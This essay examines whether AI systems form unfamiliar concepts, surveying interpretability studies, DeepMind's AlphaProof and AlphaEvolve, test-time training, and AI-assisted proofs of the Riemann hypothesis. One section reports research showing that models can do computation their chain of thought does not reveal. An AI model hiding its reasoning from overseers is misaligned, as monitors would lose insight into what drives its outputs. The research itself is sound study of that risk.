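An attention head is a part of a transformer that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for heads that become important after training. They estimated how strongly each connection in a network affects the network's output, and called the highest-scoring connections a circuit. They called a head emergent if it appeared in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

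Supervised fine-tuning and distillation produced many emergent attention heads, and most of those that appeared during fine-tuning stayed in the circuit. Under GRPO, heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model entered and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell, and only a few new ones remained at the end. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search for better ways to use existing knowledge and pathways.

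The word "emergent" can be misleading, because the base model already has all of these heads. A head is called emergent when its connections score high enough to enter the circuit. It may do something ordinary, such as copying a number from an earlier line.

Park and colleagues' interventions don't show clearly what the heads contribute. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters, switching off between five and ten emergent heads lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%, or three problems out of 30. But in the 7-billion-parameter version, switching off emergent heads raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 53.3%. For one group of heads that emerged under GRPO, increasing their activity by 30% raised the base model's MATH score from 56 to 60, but halving their activity also raised it, to 63.

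### Making a word for a machine's concept

Even if a dictionary contained a feature for an unfamiliar concept, people might not recognise it. They would read the passages where it was strongest and probably give it the nearest familiar name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) warn about this tendency in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Researchers had found a neuron that tracked whether a review was positive and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues argue that an invented word would have reminded everyone that the network's version of sentiment may differ from ours.

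They propose making new words for concepts that machines have and people lack, and expect more such concepts as machines surpass human performance. They accept that a long enough description in existing words might express any concept, but argue that people can't easily think with a paragraph or build on it. A single word like "house" can become part of "houseboat" and "courthouse", and zero was useful for the same reason.

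Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They added a token to its vocabulary and gave it the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "single". (An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network.) They then collected answers that showed some property, such as being one sentence long, along with ordinary answers to the same questions. Each training prompt ended with a request for an answer of the kind named by the new word. Training adjusted only the word's embedding $E_c$, and left the rest of the model unchanged:

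$$\min_{E_c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the answer with the property, $y^{+}$, becomes more probable relative to the ordinary answer, $y^{-}$, for the prompt *x*.

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma what the new word meant. Gemma had never seen a definition, so it might have made one up. To check, they removed the word from the prompt, put Gemma's explanation in its place, and measured whether the answers still had the property. The score is the share of the difference between ordinary answers and training examples that the explanation reproduces:

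$$\frac{\text{score with the explanation}-\text{ordinary score}}{\text{score of the training examples}-\text{ordinary score}}.$$

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to the training examples' average of 1.2. The word also shortened answers from Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have a consistent effect on models that people wouldn't expect.

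Across seven simple properties, the new words reproduced 92% of the difference on average, longer explanations 83%, and Gemma's first one-word synonym 25%. The longer explanations may have worked partly through examples rather than understanding, because Gemini wrote them by summarising Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, and those answers could themselves show the property. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with a word that made Gemma use "like" more often.

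People had chosen all seven properties, so these tests show that a model can sometimes explain a human concept it has learned from examples. Two other experiments came closer to machine concepts. In the earlier position paper, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on the answers that Gemma rated highest. Asking for extremely good answers in this sense produced an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, against 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. In the later study, they trained a word for answers to which Gemini would assign higher probability, a property that is easy to define but for which people have no intuition. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt.

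No one has yet used the method on a concept that a model formed during reinforcement learning. In principle, researchers could train a word on the difference between solutions written before and after RLVR, then ask the model what the word means. Even if the explanation passed the test, that would only show that it was useful to a model, as "lack" was, and people might learn nothing from it. In *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of both studies, Hewitt adds that researchers don't know when models can give such explanations, and that the ability may be weaker for concepts less closely tied to particular words.

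### Strange text in the chain of thought

DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning. Its base model had learned from both languages, and the reward didn't depend on which one it used. When DeepSeek trained the later R1 model, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

That reduction doesn't show that mixing languages let the model express ideas that neither language could express alone. Any additional reward can pull a model away from what works best for accuracy, and some steps may be shorter or more familiar in one of the languages. A bilingual engineer may similarly switch languages mid-calculation without having any concept that other engineers lack.

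Odd text can also persist without doing anything useful. If a meaningless phrase is equally common in successful and failed rollouts, GRPO on average doesn't change how common it is, though it may still spread by chance. Stopping a model from writing a piece of text is one way to test whether that text matters. Hu, Ward and colleagues did this in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) with the hesitations that reasoning models often write, such as "wait" and "hmm". Their evidence about reinforcement learning is indirect because they studied a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

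Hu and colleagues trained a set of features to reproduce the changes in one part of each layer, and added them to the original network. About 2.5% of the features accounted for the hesitations. Removing that 2.5% reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per thousand tokens and made the responses less than half as long. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four tests and fell from 26% to 20% on the fourth, the 2025 AIME.

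In one solution, the model had reached the correct answer, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". Hu and colleagues found no learned feature that checked the 70 or represented doubt about it. The word seemed to be mostly an automatic response, triggered by representations that the original model already had. Much of what looks like careful thought in a trace may therefore contribute little to the answer, at least on easier problems.

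Text can also improve a model's answers when it is irrelevant to the task. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, gave 13 leading models artificial reasoning tasks with irrelevant filler tokens. The filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, though not for every model or every kind of filler. A transformer runs all its layers at each token, and later tokens can use the results, so even meaningless tokens allow more computation. Baherwani and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made one large Qwen model strongly favor certain filler, with no lasting gain in accuracy.

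Deleting a strange passage can lower accuracy even if the passage has no meaning. A better test would replace it with filler of the same length and, separately, with a plain English version. If the filler works as well, the passage mainly provided time to compute. If the plain English version works as well, the passage expressed familiar ideas in unfamiliar words. It would be a serious possibility that the passage encodes an unfamiliar concept only if both replacements lowered accuracy, and even then the translator might have misunderstood the passage.

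Familiar wording does not guarantee familiar concepts. Models treat the ordinary English word "lack" as a request for brevity, but a reader could not tell this from a prompt that contains it. Similarly, a chain of thought in perfect English could use "symmetric" or "simple" for a property that mathematicians have never singled out. Baherwani and colleagues also found that leading models can do useful computation that leaves no readable trace, so even a clear chain of thought may omit the step that depended on a new idea.

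## How AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve went beyond human results

A system that beats the best known human result has produced a new solution, but the ideas behind it may still be old. Two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, help to distinguish new solutions from new ideas. Both combine a language model with search and an automatic check, but only AlphaProof trains its model by reinforcement learning, while AlphaEvolve leaves the model's weights unchanged.

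### How AlphaProof learns to prove theorems

A proof in Lean is a series of commands, each of which changes what remains to be proved. For example, in a proof that *n*(*n* + 1) is even for every whole number *n*, one command could split the claim into two goals, one for even *n* and one for odd *n*. The proof is complete when later commands have proved both. After each command, Lean either reports the remaining goals or rejects the command.

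AlphaProof treats this as a game in which the moves are lines of Lean and a finished proof is a win. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) and the blog post *alphaproof and the imo* describe the method, which works as follows:

1. A version of Google's Gemini model translates problems from ordinary language into Lean. DeepMind began with about a million problems, and Nature Asia (2025) puts the number of translated statements at 80 million.
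2. A second language model, the prover, learns from Lean's main library which steps usually occur in proofs.
3. For each translated statement, a tree search like AlphaZero's uses the prover's suggestions to look for a proof or a disproof.
4. When Lean accepts a proof, training makes the prover more likely to suggest steps like the ones in it, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

Translation errors do little harm because Lean can still check any proof or disproof of a mistranslated statement, even if that statement is false.

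Yang and colleagues distinguish the source of a system's rewards from the source of its tasks. AlphaProof's rewards come from Lean and require no human judgment, but most of its tasks began as problems that people wrote. It also lacks AlphaZero's self-play, so it needs another source of problems of the right difficulty.

To solve a hard contest problem, AlphaProof generated variations of it, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) describes these variations as a curriculum of easier problems aimed at a single hard one. For example, if a problem concerns all pairs of whole numbers *a* and *b*, one variation might assume that *a* = *b*. People designed the easier versions in the star-network experiments, whereas AlphaProof generated its own without a teacher that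 knew the solution.

### The 2024 olympiad and what came after

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, after people translated them into Lean. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the gold-medal threshold, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours, whereas the systems took up to three days on some problems.

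AI has since improved well beyond this level. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) notes that systems from Google and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 olympiad. MiniMax's *MaxProof* reports that the company's M3 model scored above the human gold threshold on the same problems and on those of the 2026 US olympiad. Systems such as AlphaEvolve have also improved on the best known results for open research problems, so school contests no longer show the limits of what AI can do.

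### What AlphaProof's proofs contained

The 2024 proofs are still informative because people have read them closely. Problem 2 is to find all positive whole numbers *a* and *b* for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ eventually stops changing as *n* grows. The only answer is *a* = *b* = 1, and the trick to proving it is to look at remainders after division by *ab* + 1.

This number has no factor in common with *a* or *b*. A theorem that Euler proved in the 18th century therefore supplies arbitrarily large exponents *k* for which $a^k$ and $b^k$ both leave a remainder of 1. It follows that

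$$a\,(a^{k-1}+b)=a^k+ab\equiv 1+ab\equiv 0 \pmod{ab+1},$$

so *ab* + 1 divides $a^{k-1}+b$, and by the same argument $b^{k-1}+a$. It must therefore divide the constant value that the common divisor settles on. But when *n* = *k*, the first number leaves the same remainder as 1 + *b*. So *ab* + 1 also divides *b* + 1, which is possible only if *a* = 1. Swapping the letters gives *b* = 1.

According to *alphaproof and the imo*, AlphaProof found this trick, and its proof closely resembles one of the official solutions. The one oddity is that AlphaProof first proved what would follow if *ab* + 1 divided the common divisor, and then proved that it does. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had failed the problem in about a dozen attempts, but it wrote a valid informal proof after a hint to consider *ab* + 1. Problem 2 therefore required a known theorem and a well-chosen number, and neither was far beyond an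 ordinary language model of the time.

Only five contestants solved Problem 6, which concerns a function that must satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of inputs. People usually begin by proving general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice. As far as the blog's author could tell, AlphaProof proved nothing general about the function. It applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. If anything, this proof uses fewer abstractions than a human one. Lean accepts any valid proof, so AlphaProof's training didn't favor proofs that explain why a result is true.

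Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner who helped grade the solutions, was more impressed, writing that finding "a non-obvious construction like this" was well beyond what he had thought possible at the time. But a construction can be hard to find without containing a new concept. Similarly, AlphaZero's bishop move was surprising but combined plans that already had names.

The two problems that AlphaProof failed to solve may be better evidence about concepts. DeepMind's team took over a day to state one of them in Lean, because it concerns strategies for crossing a grid with hidden obstacles. For the other, every solution the blog's author had seen relied on an invented way of keeping track of a sequence, usually a diagram. Neither problem has an obvious set of standard techniques, so solvers have to devise their own way of organising the information. AlphaProof succeeded where a known trick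 or persistence was enough, though a handful of problems from one contest can't establish a general limit.

### AlphaEvolve searches with a fixed model

AlphaEvolve looks for programs with high scores. The user provides a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each attempt. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop:

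1. The system selects programs from a database of earlier attempts and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model proposes changes to the code.
3. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
4. The best working programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

The selection rules also preserve some variety, so that copies of one early success don't take over the database.

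Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for the desired object rather than construct it directly. Suppose the aim is to connect 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming a triangle or a four-sided loop. The language model writes a search program, which then gets, say, 100 seconds to find the best network it can. One slow call to the language model can start millions of trials that each take little compute. Each new program can also begin from the best network so far, so a record may come from several programs, some good at rough exploration and others at small refinements.

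AlphaEvolve's earlier successes change the language model's next prompt but not its weights. The first version used Gemini 2.0 models, which Google had almost certainly trained further after pretraining, so AlphaEvolve is not a pure test of a base model. Its records still show how far a model can get on a new problem without reinforcement learning on that problem, using knowledge it already has, a large amount of search and a reliable score.

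### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known record concerns multiplying matrices, which are square or rectangular tables of numbers. The usual method for two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. The top-right entry of the product, for example, is $a_{11}b_{12}+a_{12}b_{22}$, and Strassen calculates it as

$$a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22})+(a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22}.$$

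This also takes two multiplications, but each of them helps to produce another entry too, and such reuse saves one multiplication overall.

A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks. Applying Strassen's method first to the blocks and then inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the usual method. In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. The saving compounds when larger matrices are repeatedly divided into blocks. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, the count falls from $49^5$ to $48^5$, or by about 10%.

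Other researchers soon improved the scheme. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers. They relied on the fact that, for any invertible matrices *U*, *V* and *W*,

$$AB=U\,\big(U^{-1}AV\big)\big(V^{-1}BW\big)\,W^{-1}.$$

Changing *U*, *V* and *W* changes the coefficients in a scheme but not the number of multiplications, and Dumas and colleagues found a choice that leaves only fractions as coefficients. *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) independently reached a similar result. The scheme Dumas and colleagues found needed 315 other operations, mostly additions. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces this to 204, still with 48 multiplications.

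Mathematicians can therefore use and adapt the scheme, but they understand less about why it exists. Dumas and colleagues found that certain symmetries leave it unchanged, though they write that the origin of such symmetries remains unclear. Their origin is also unclear in several schemes that people found, so this gap in the theory is not a sign of an idea that only a machine can grasp.

### The same problem without human text

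DeepMind had already tackled matrix multiplication in 2022 with AlphaTensor, which used AlphaZero's approach and no language model. AlphaTensor plays a one-player game. The starting position is a three-dimensional array of numbers, *T*, that represents matrix multiplication. Each move subtracts a simple array that corresponds to one multiplication, and the game ends when only zeros remain. A game of *r* moves therefore gives a scheme with *r* multiplications:

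$$T=\sum_{i=1}^{r} M_i\otimes N_i\otimes O_i.$$

The matrices $M_i$ and $N_i$ specify which combinations of entries to multiply, and $O_i$ specifies where to add the result. Shorter games earn higher rewards. AlphaTensor learned from its own games and from artificial examples made by multiplying out random moves, so its training data included no human writing.

For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a scheme with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Addition and subtraction are the same in this arithmetic, so more terms cancel than with ordinary numbers. For ordinary numbers, AlphaTensor did no better than 49 multiplications.

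The mathematician Igor Kaporin had also published a 48-multiplication scheme for complex numbers in November 2024, before AlphaEvolve. He found it with nonlinear least squares, a standard numerical method that gradually reduces the error in a set of equations.

| Method | Language model | Reinforcement learning | Multiplications | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen, applied twice | No | No | 49 | Any |
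| AlphaTensor, 2022 | No | Yes | 47 | Modulo 2 |
| Kaporin, 2024 | No | No | 48 | Complex |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Yes | No | 48 | Complex |

The table shows that neither human text nor reinforcement learning was necessary to improve on 49. The three later methods all explored a very large number of possibilities and checked them with an exact test. Kaporin's result makes it hard to argue that getting from 49 to 48 required a machine to form an unfamiliar concept. Comparing AlphaTensor with AlphaEvolve doesn't isolate the value of human text, because the two systems also differ in their training, their search and the kinds of numbers they tried.

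AlphaTensor shows that reinforcement learning and search can, without learning from any human text, improve on a method that had stood for half a century. People still supplied the mathematics by turning the problem into a game with a clear score.

### Sixty-seven mathematical problems

Single records can mislead because people seldom publicise failures. Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, therefore reported AlphaEvolve's results on every problem in a set of 67, which included both solved and open problems. It matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several, but sometimes fell short. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. The researchers think experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

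One success concerned Kakeya sets, which contain a complete line in every direction. The aim is to make such a set as small as possible in a grid where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number *p*. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a set of at most

$$\tfrac14p^3+\tfrac78p^2-\tfrac18$$

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5, this is 53 of the grid's 125 points. Google's Deep Think model proved the formula, and AlphaProof turned the proof into Lean. Mathematicians already knew the first two terms, so the improvement was only in the smaller remainder.

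AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set also closely resembles one in the literature. The team had not given AlphaEvolve the relevant paper, but Gemini's training data may have included it or related work. The resemblance fits the idea that the model supplied familiar elements and the search found a good way to combine them.

Expert advice nearly always improved the results. In a related problem, AlphaEvolve first found sets that left out only on the order of *q* log *q* of the grid's $q^2$ points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when *q* is large. It soon found sets that left out nearly that many, and eventually matched the target. The hint gave a target without a method, so the model could evidently produce the necessary ideas but had not developed them far enough. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts in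 other projects spent months working out which constraints and scoring rules would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's records therefore depend on people's judgment while it is running, as well as on the human text in its training data.

Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at results already within reach, for which nobody had taken the time to find "the right combination of standard ideas". They doubt that it is the right tool for problems that need deep new insights. This is unusually direct evidence that AlphaEvolve succeeds by combining known ideas in new ways, since it comes from mathematicians who examined the constructions. In one case, though, its output led the researchers to a better construction. AlphaEvolve had built a set from complicated surfaces, and the researchers replaced them with simpler surfaces and added ideas from probability. The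 result improved on both AlphaEvolve's construction and the best known one.

### Adding reinforcement learning to the search

Unlike AlphaEvolve, Yuksekgonul and colleagues' system, TTT-Discover, trains the model during the search. It trains gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, on one problem at a time. A run has 50 steps of 512 attempts each and costs about $500.

The training differs from ordinary RLVR because a discovery needs one excellent solution, and the average attempt doesn't matter. For an attempt with reward *R*, the score that determines the update is, apart from a KL penalty,

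$$\frac{e^{\beta R}}{\text{average of } e^{\beta R}}-1.$$

If four attempts earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2, ordinary training subtracts the average of 0.75, so the last two score above zero. With β = 2, the formula instead gives scores of about −0.94, −0.94, −0.54 and +2.41. Only the best attempt becomes more likely, and the third becomes less likely even though it was better than average. The system also keeps earlier solutions and often starts new attempts from the most promising ones.

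Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave the untrained model the same number of attempts (25,600), each starting from scratch. On some problems they also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with the same model.

| Problem | Best human | Fixed model, separate attempts | Fixed model, OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
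| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Cleaning up noisy gene data (higher) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Speed of a graphics-chip program, in microseconds (lower) | 1,371 | 5,390 | Not tested | 1,161 |

TTT-Discover had the best score in every row, but its lead varied a lot. On the gene data, it barely beat OpenEvolve, even though OpenEvolve's long prompts left many attempts without room to finish. On the second inequality, a later version of AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.9610 with a fixed model and remained ahead of TTT-Discover. On Erdős's problem, the fixed model beat both the human record and AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 just by making many separate attempts.

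The table doesn't separate the effect of training from that of reusing earlier solutions. For the graphics-chip program, a further experiment does.

| Starts from earlier solutions | Training | Best time, in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | 5,352 |
| No | Favours the best attempts | 5,274 |
| Yes | None | 2,061 |
| Yes | Raises the average reward | 1,986 |
| Yes | Favours the best attempts | 1,203 |

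Reuse alone cut the time by about 60%, while training alone made almost no difference. Compared with reuse alone, adding ordinary training cut the time by only 4%, but adding training that favoured the best attempts cut it by 42%, enough to beat the best human program. These figures come from the best result of each run, so luck may explain part of the differences. Still, the experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can improve on search with a fixed model if the training is designed for discovery and the model can build on its earlier solutions.

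Two systems from October 2026 also suggest that search and training complement each other. *HarnessTTT* (2026) trains one model to write programs that control how a second, fixed model works on a problem. With the same number of attempts, this beat leaving the first model untrained, and it reached better results sooner than training the second model. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains a small model to give strategic guidance to a stronger fixed model, and reports that this can work much better than leaving the small model untrained or training a model to write solutions itself. Both systems improved by learning which approach to try, without changing the model that carried it out. *CURIO* (2026), which adds a reward for exploring unfamiliar possibilities, also treats search and training as complementary.

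### Did the training lead to new ideas?

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that discovery problems by definition require ideas beyond everything humanity knows. Their formal definition is much weaker, requiring only that a solution score higher than the previous best. A program that beat the record by one microsecond would qualify, even if it used the same methods with slightly better settings.

The solutions mostly look like skilled use of known methods. For the first inequality, the model improved its early results with linear programming, following an approach from the human literature. It then improved them further by focusing on the few constraints closest to being violated. Nobody suggested this step during the run, but it is a familiar technique in optimisation. For Erdős's problem, the model found an asymmetric function with 600 steps, whereas AlphaEvolve's was symmetric and had 95.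 The new function has a very different form, but the program that found it combined standard search methods.

The organisers of the graphics-chip competition reviewed the winning program and described its strategy as "similar to the current best human solutions, but executed on better". The program combined more operations into single steps than most human entries did, which reduced the time spent moving data in and out of memory.

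TTT-Discover also needs a reward that is slightly higher for a slightly better attempt. Lean doesn't provide one for proofs, because it either accepts a complete proof or rejects it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with pass/fail rewards to future work.

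## What mathematicians found in the AI proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof has to contain every idea it depends on, so experts can in principle check whether any of the ideas are new. But many of these proofs are so long or badly written that experts have only begun to read them.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The zeros of the Riemann zeta function control how far the number of primes up to *x* can stray from the standard estimate. A zero with real part β allows an error of roughly $x^\beta$. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2, which would keep the error as small as possible. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis states only that the real parts of all the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Earlier methods could not rule out zeros with real parts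 arbitrarily close to 1.

On October 6, OpenAI released more than 370 mathematical results, including a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10²² primes up to 10²⁴. Ignoring smaller factors, the 7/8 bound limits the error in the estimate of that count to about 10²¹, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹².

Mathematicians had long expected that proving even the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis, would require new concepts. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof used no new concepts and instead relied on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, a number theorist whose own techniques appear in the proof, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

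Baiying Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, explains how the argument works. It estimates one average, *J*(*Z*), in two ways, and shows that the estimates would contradict each other if a zero lay too far to the right:

1. A direct estimate shows that *J*(*Z*) grows no faster than about $Z^{3/16}$. The average is built from the coefficients of the cubic theta function, a highly symmetric function that number theorists have studied since the 1970s.
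2. Poisson summation, a standard formula, rewrites *J*(*Z*) as a main term plus many others. The main term contains the reciprocal of a close relative of the zeta function, and this reciprocal becomes infinite wherever the relative has a zero. If the zeros furthest to the right have real part β, the main term grows about as fast as $Z^{\beta-11/16}$.
3. Further estimates show that the other terms are too small to cancel the main term.

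If β were 0.9, the main term would grow like $Z^{0.2125}$, but the direct estimate allows only $Z^{0.1875}$. The two growth rates match at β = 7/8, so no zero can lie beyond that point.

*Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (Xu and Sang, 2026) traces the background to Patterson's 1977 work on the cubic theta function, his 1979 work with Heath-Brown, and formulas that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł published in 2024. Several of the estimates come from OpenAI's paper, so the AI system did more than combine existing results. But Dunn and Radziwiłł are leading experts in these methods, and Dunn's description fits what this report calls a new combination.

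People also quickly learned the argument's main ideas well enough to make tiny improvements to its bound. By October 10, Liu had varied three of the argument's parameters, with help from an OpenAI model, and lowered the bound from 0.875 to about 0.874957. He also proved that no other choice of parameters could do better with the same estimates. Xu and Sang then changed one of the estimates and reached 0.8748867.

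### From 17 million lines of Lean to a written proof

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13, …. He released it only as Lean code. The code filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The organisations behind Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day.

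At first, mathematicians learned from this that the hypothesis was true, but not why. Alpöge's short announcement made little sense to experts, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that it read "like it was written by an insane person". *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Alpöge had held back a written version, which he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages. Much of the Lean code turned out to be unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein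 confirmed that it proves the same theorems.

A proof in ordinary mathematical writing also appeared before the end of the month. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) follows Sernau's arrangement and is nearly 700 pages long. Liu used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to help with both the reasoning and the drafting. The paper relies only on published results and its own proofs, not on the Lean code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof.

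### The main idea of the Riemann proof

The proof adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov developed for an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns equations in modular arithmetic and similar finite number systems. To put an upper limit on the number of solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions.

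Repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's announcement, which says that he and Claude replaced the repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift in the chain replaces one repetition. Claude suggested using about √*X* lifts for primes up to *X*. Alpöge expected this detail alone to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Liu's version uses 1,024 lifts in a calculation with *x* = 1,000,000.

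Liu's account shows why the length matters. Let *R* measure how far a weighted sum over primes exceeds its expected value, and let *m* be the length of the chain. The proof considers a space of symmetric functions of dimension *D* and a subspace of dimension *n*, which is almost as large. It estimates the same volume from above and below, and the two estimates imply

$$D(A-3L)\le n(A-mR+L)+2DI_0.$$

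Here *A* is a normalising constant, and *L* and $I_0$ are error terms. Rearranging gives

$$nmR\le (n-D)(A+L)+4DL+2DI_0.$$

The first term on the right is never positive, because *n* is at most *D* and *A* + *L* is at least zero. Dropping it and dividing by *nm* leaves

$$R\le\frac{D}{n}\cdot\frac{4L+2I_0}{m}.$$

A longer chain therefore tightens the limit on *R*, just as more repetitions tightened Stepanov's limit. After rescaling, the error terms contribute only an arbitrarily small power of *x*. With *m* close to √*x*, the excess is at most about $x^{-1/2}$, which rules out zeros to the right of 1/2.

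Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both decades old, so the proof looks like another new combination of known methods. But using a long chain of lifts in place of repeated zeros could also become a new teachable concept if mathematicians start to use it as a single tool. On November 29, Liu and the company Axiom Math separately published extensions of the theorem to two further families of number systems. Both reused the strategy of theta lifts and determinants, though they carried it out differently and applied it only to problems closely related to the original.

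It is also hard to say how much of the idea came from Claude. Alpöge says he had combined two ideas in a simplified setting, one of them itself new, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then got further than he had. According to Quanta Magazine, this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the AI. Alpöge's timeline also begins with a result from OpenAI's October release, so the proof drew on very recent AI work as well as older human mathematics.

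A human proof of the same theorem would be a useful comparison, but none exists yet. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has been working on a separate 940-page manuscript. Mowshowitz reports that, as of November 25, Masullo considered it far from ready and acknowledged a number of problems with it.

### Tao's expectation and a map of the proof

In March 2026, Terence Tao said that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. In October, he said that the problem was still beyond AI, and predicted that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador recounts both remarks and writes that, from what experts understand of it so far, the proof seems to use no new type of mathematics.

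Tao was wrong about the date, but his first remark may still turn out to be correct. He had allowed for two possibilities, and the proof seems to fit the second.

Zador tried to measure how widely the proof draws on different fields of mathematics. With Claude's help, he sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields by title and topic. He then assigned each Lean file to a field by its name and the names of the results in it. He compared the proof with four others: OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and human proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

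The Riemann proof was the broadest. Its steps were spread as widely as if they had been divided evenly among 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps joined two different fields. This fits the hypothesis that Claude's advantage lay in its knowledge of many areas, because few people know 12 fields well enough to combine them.

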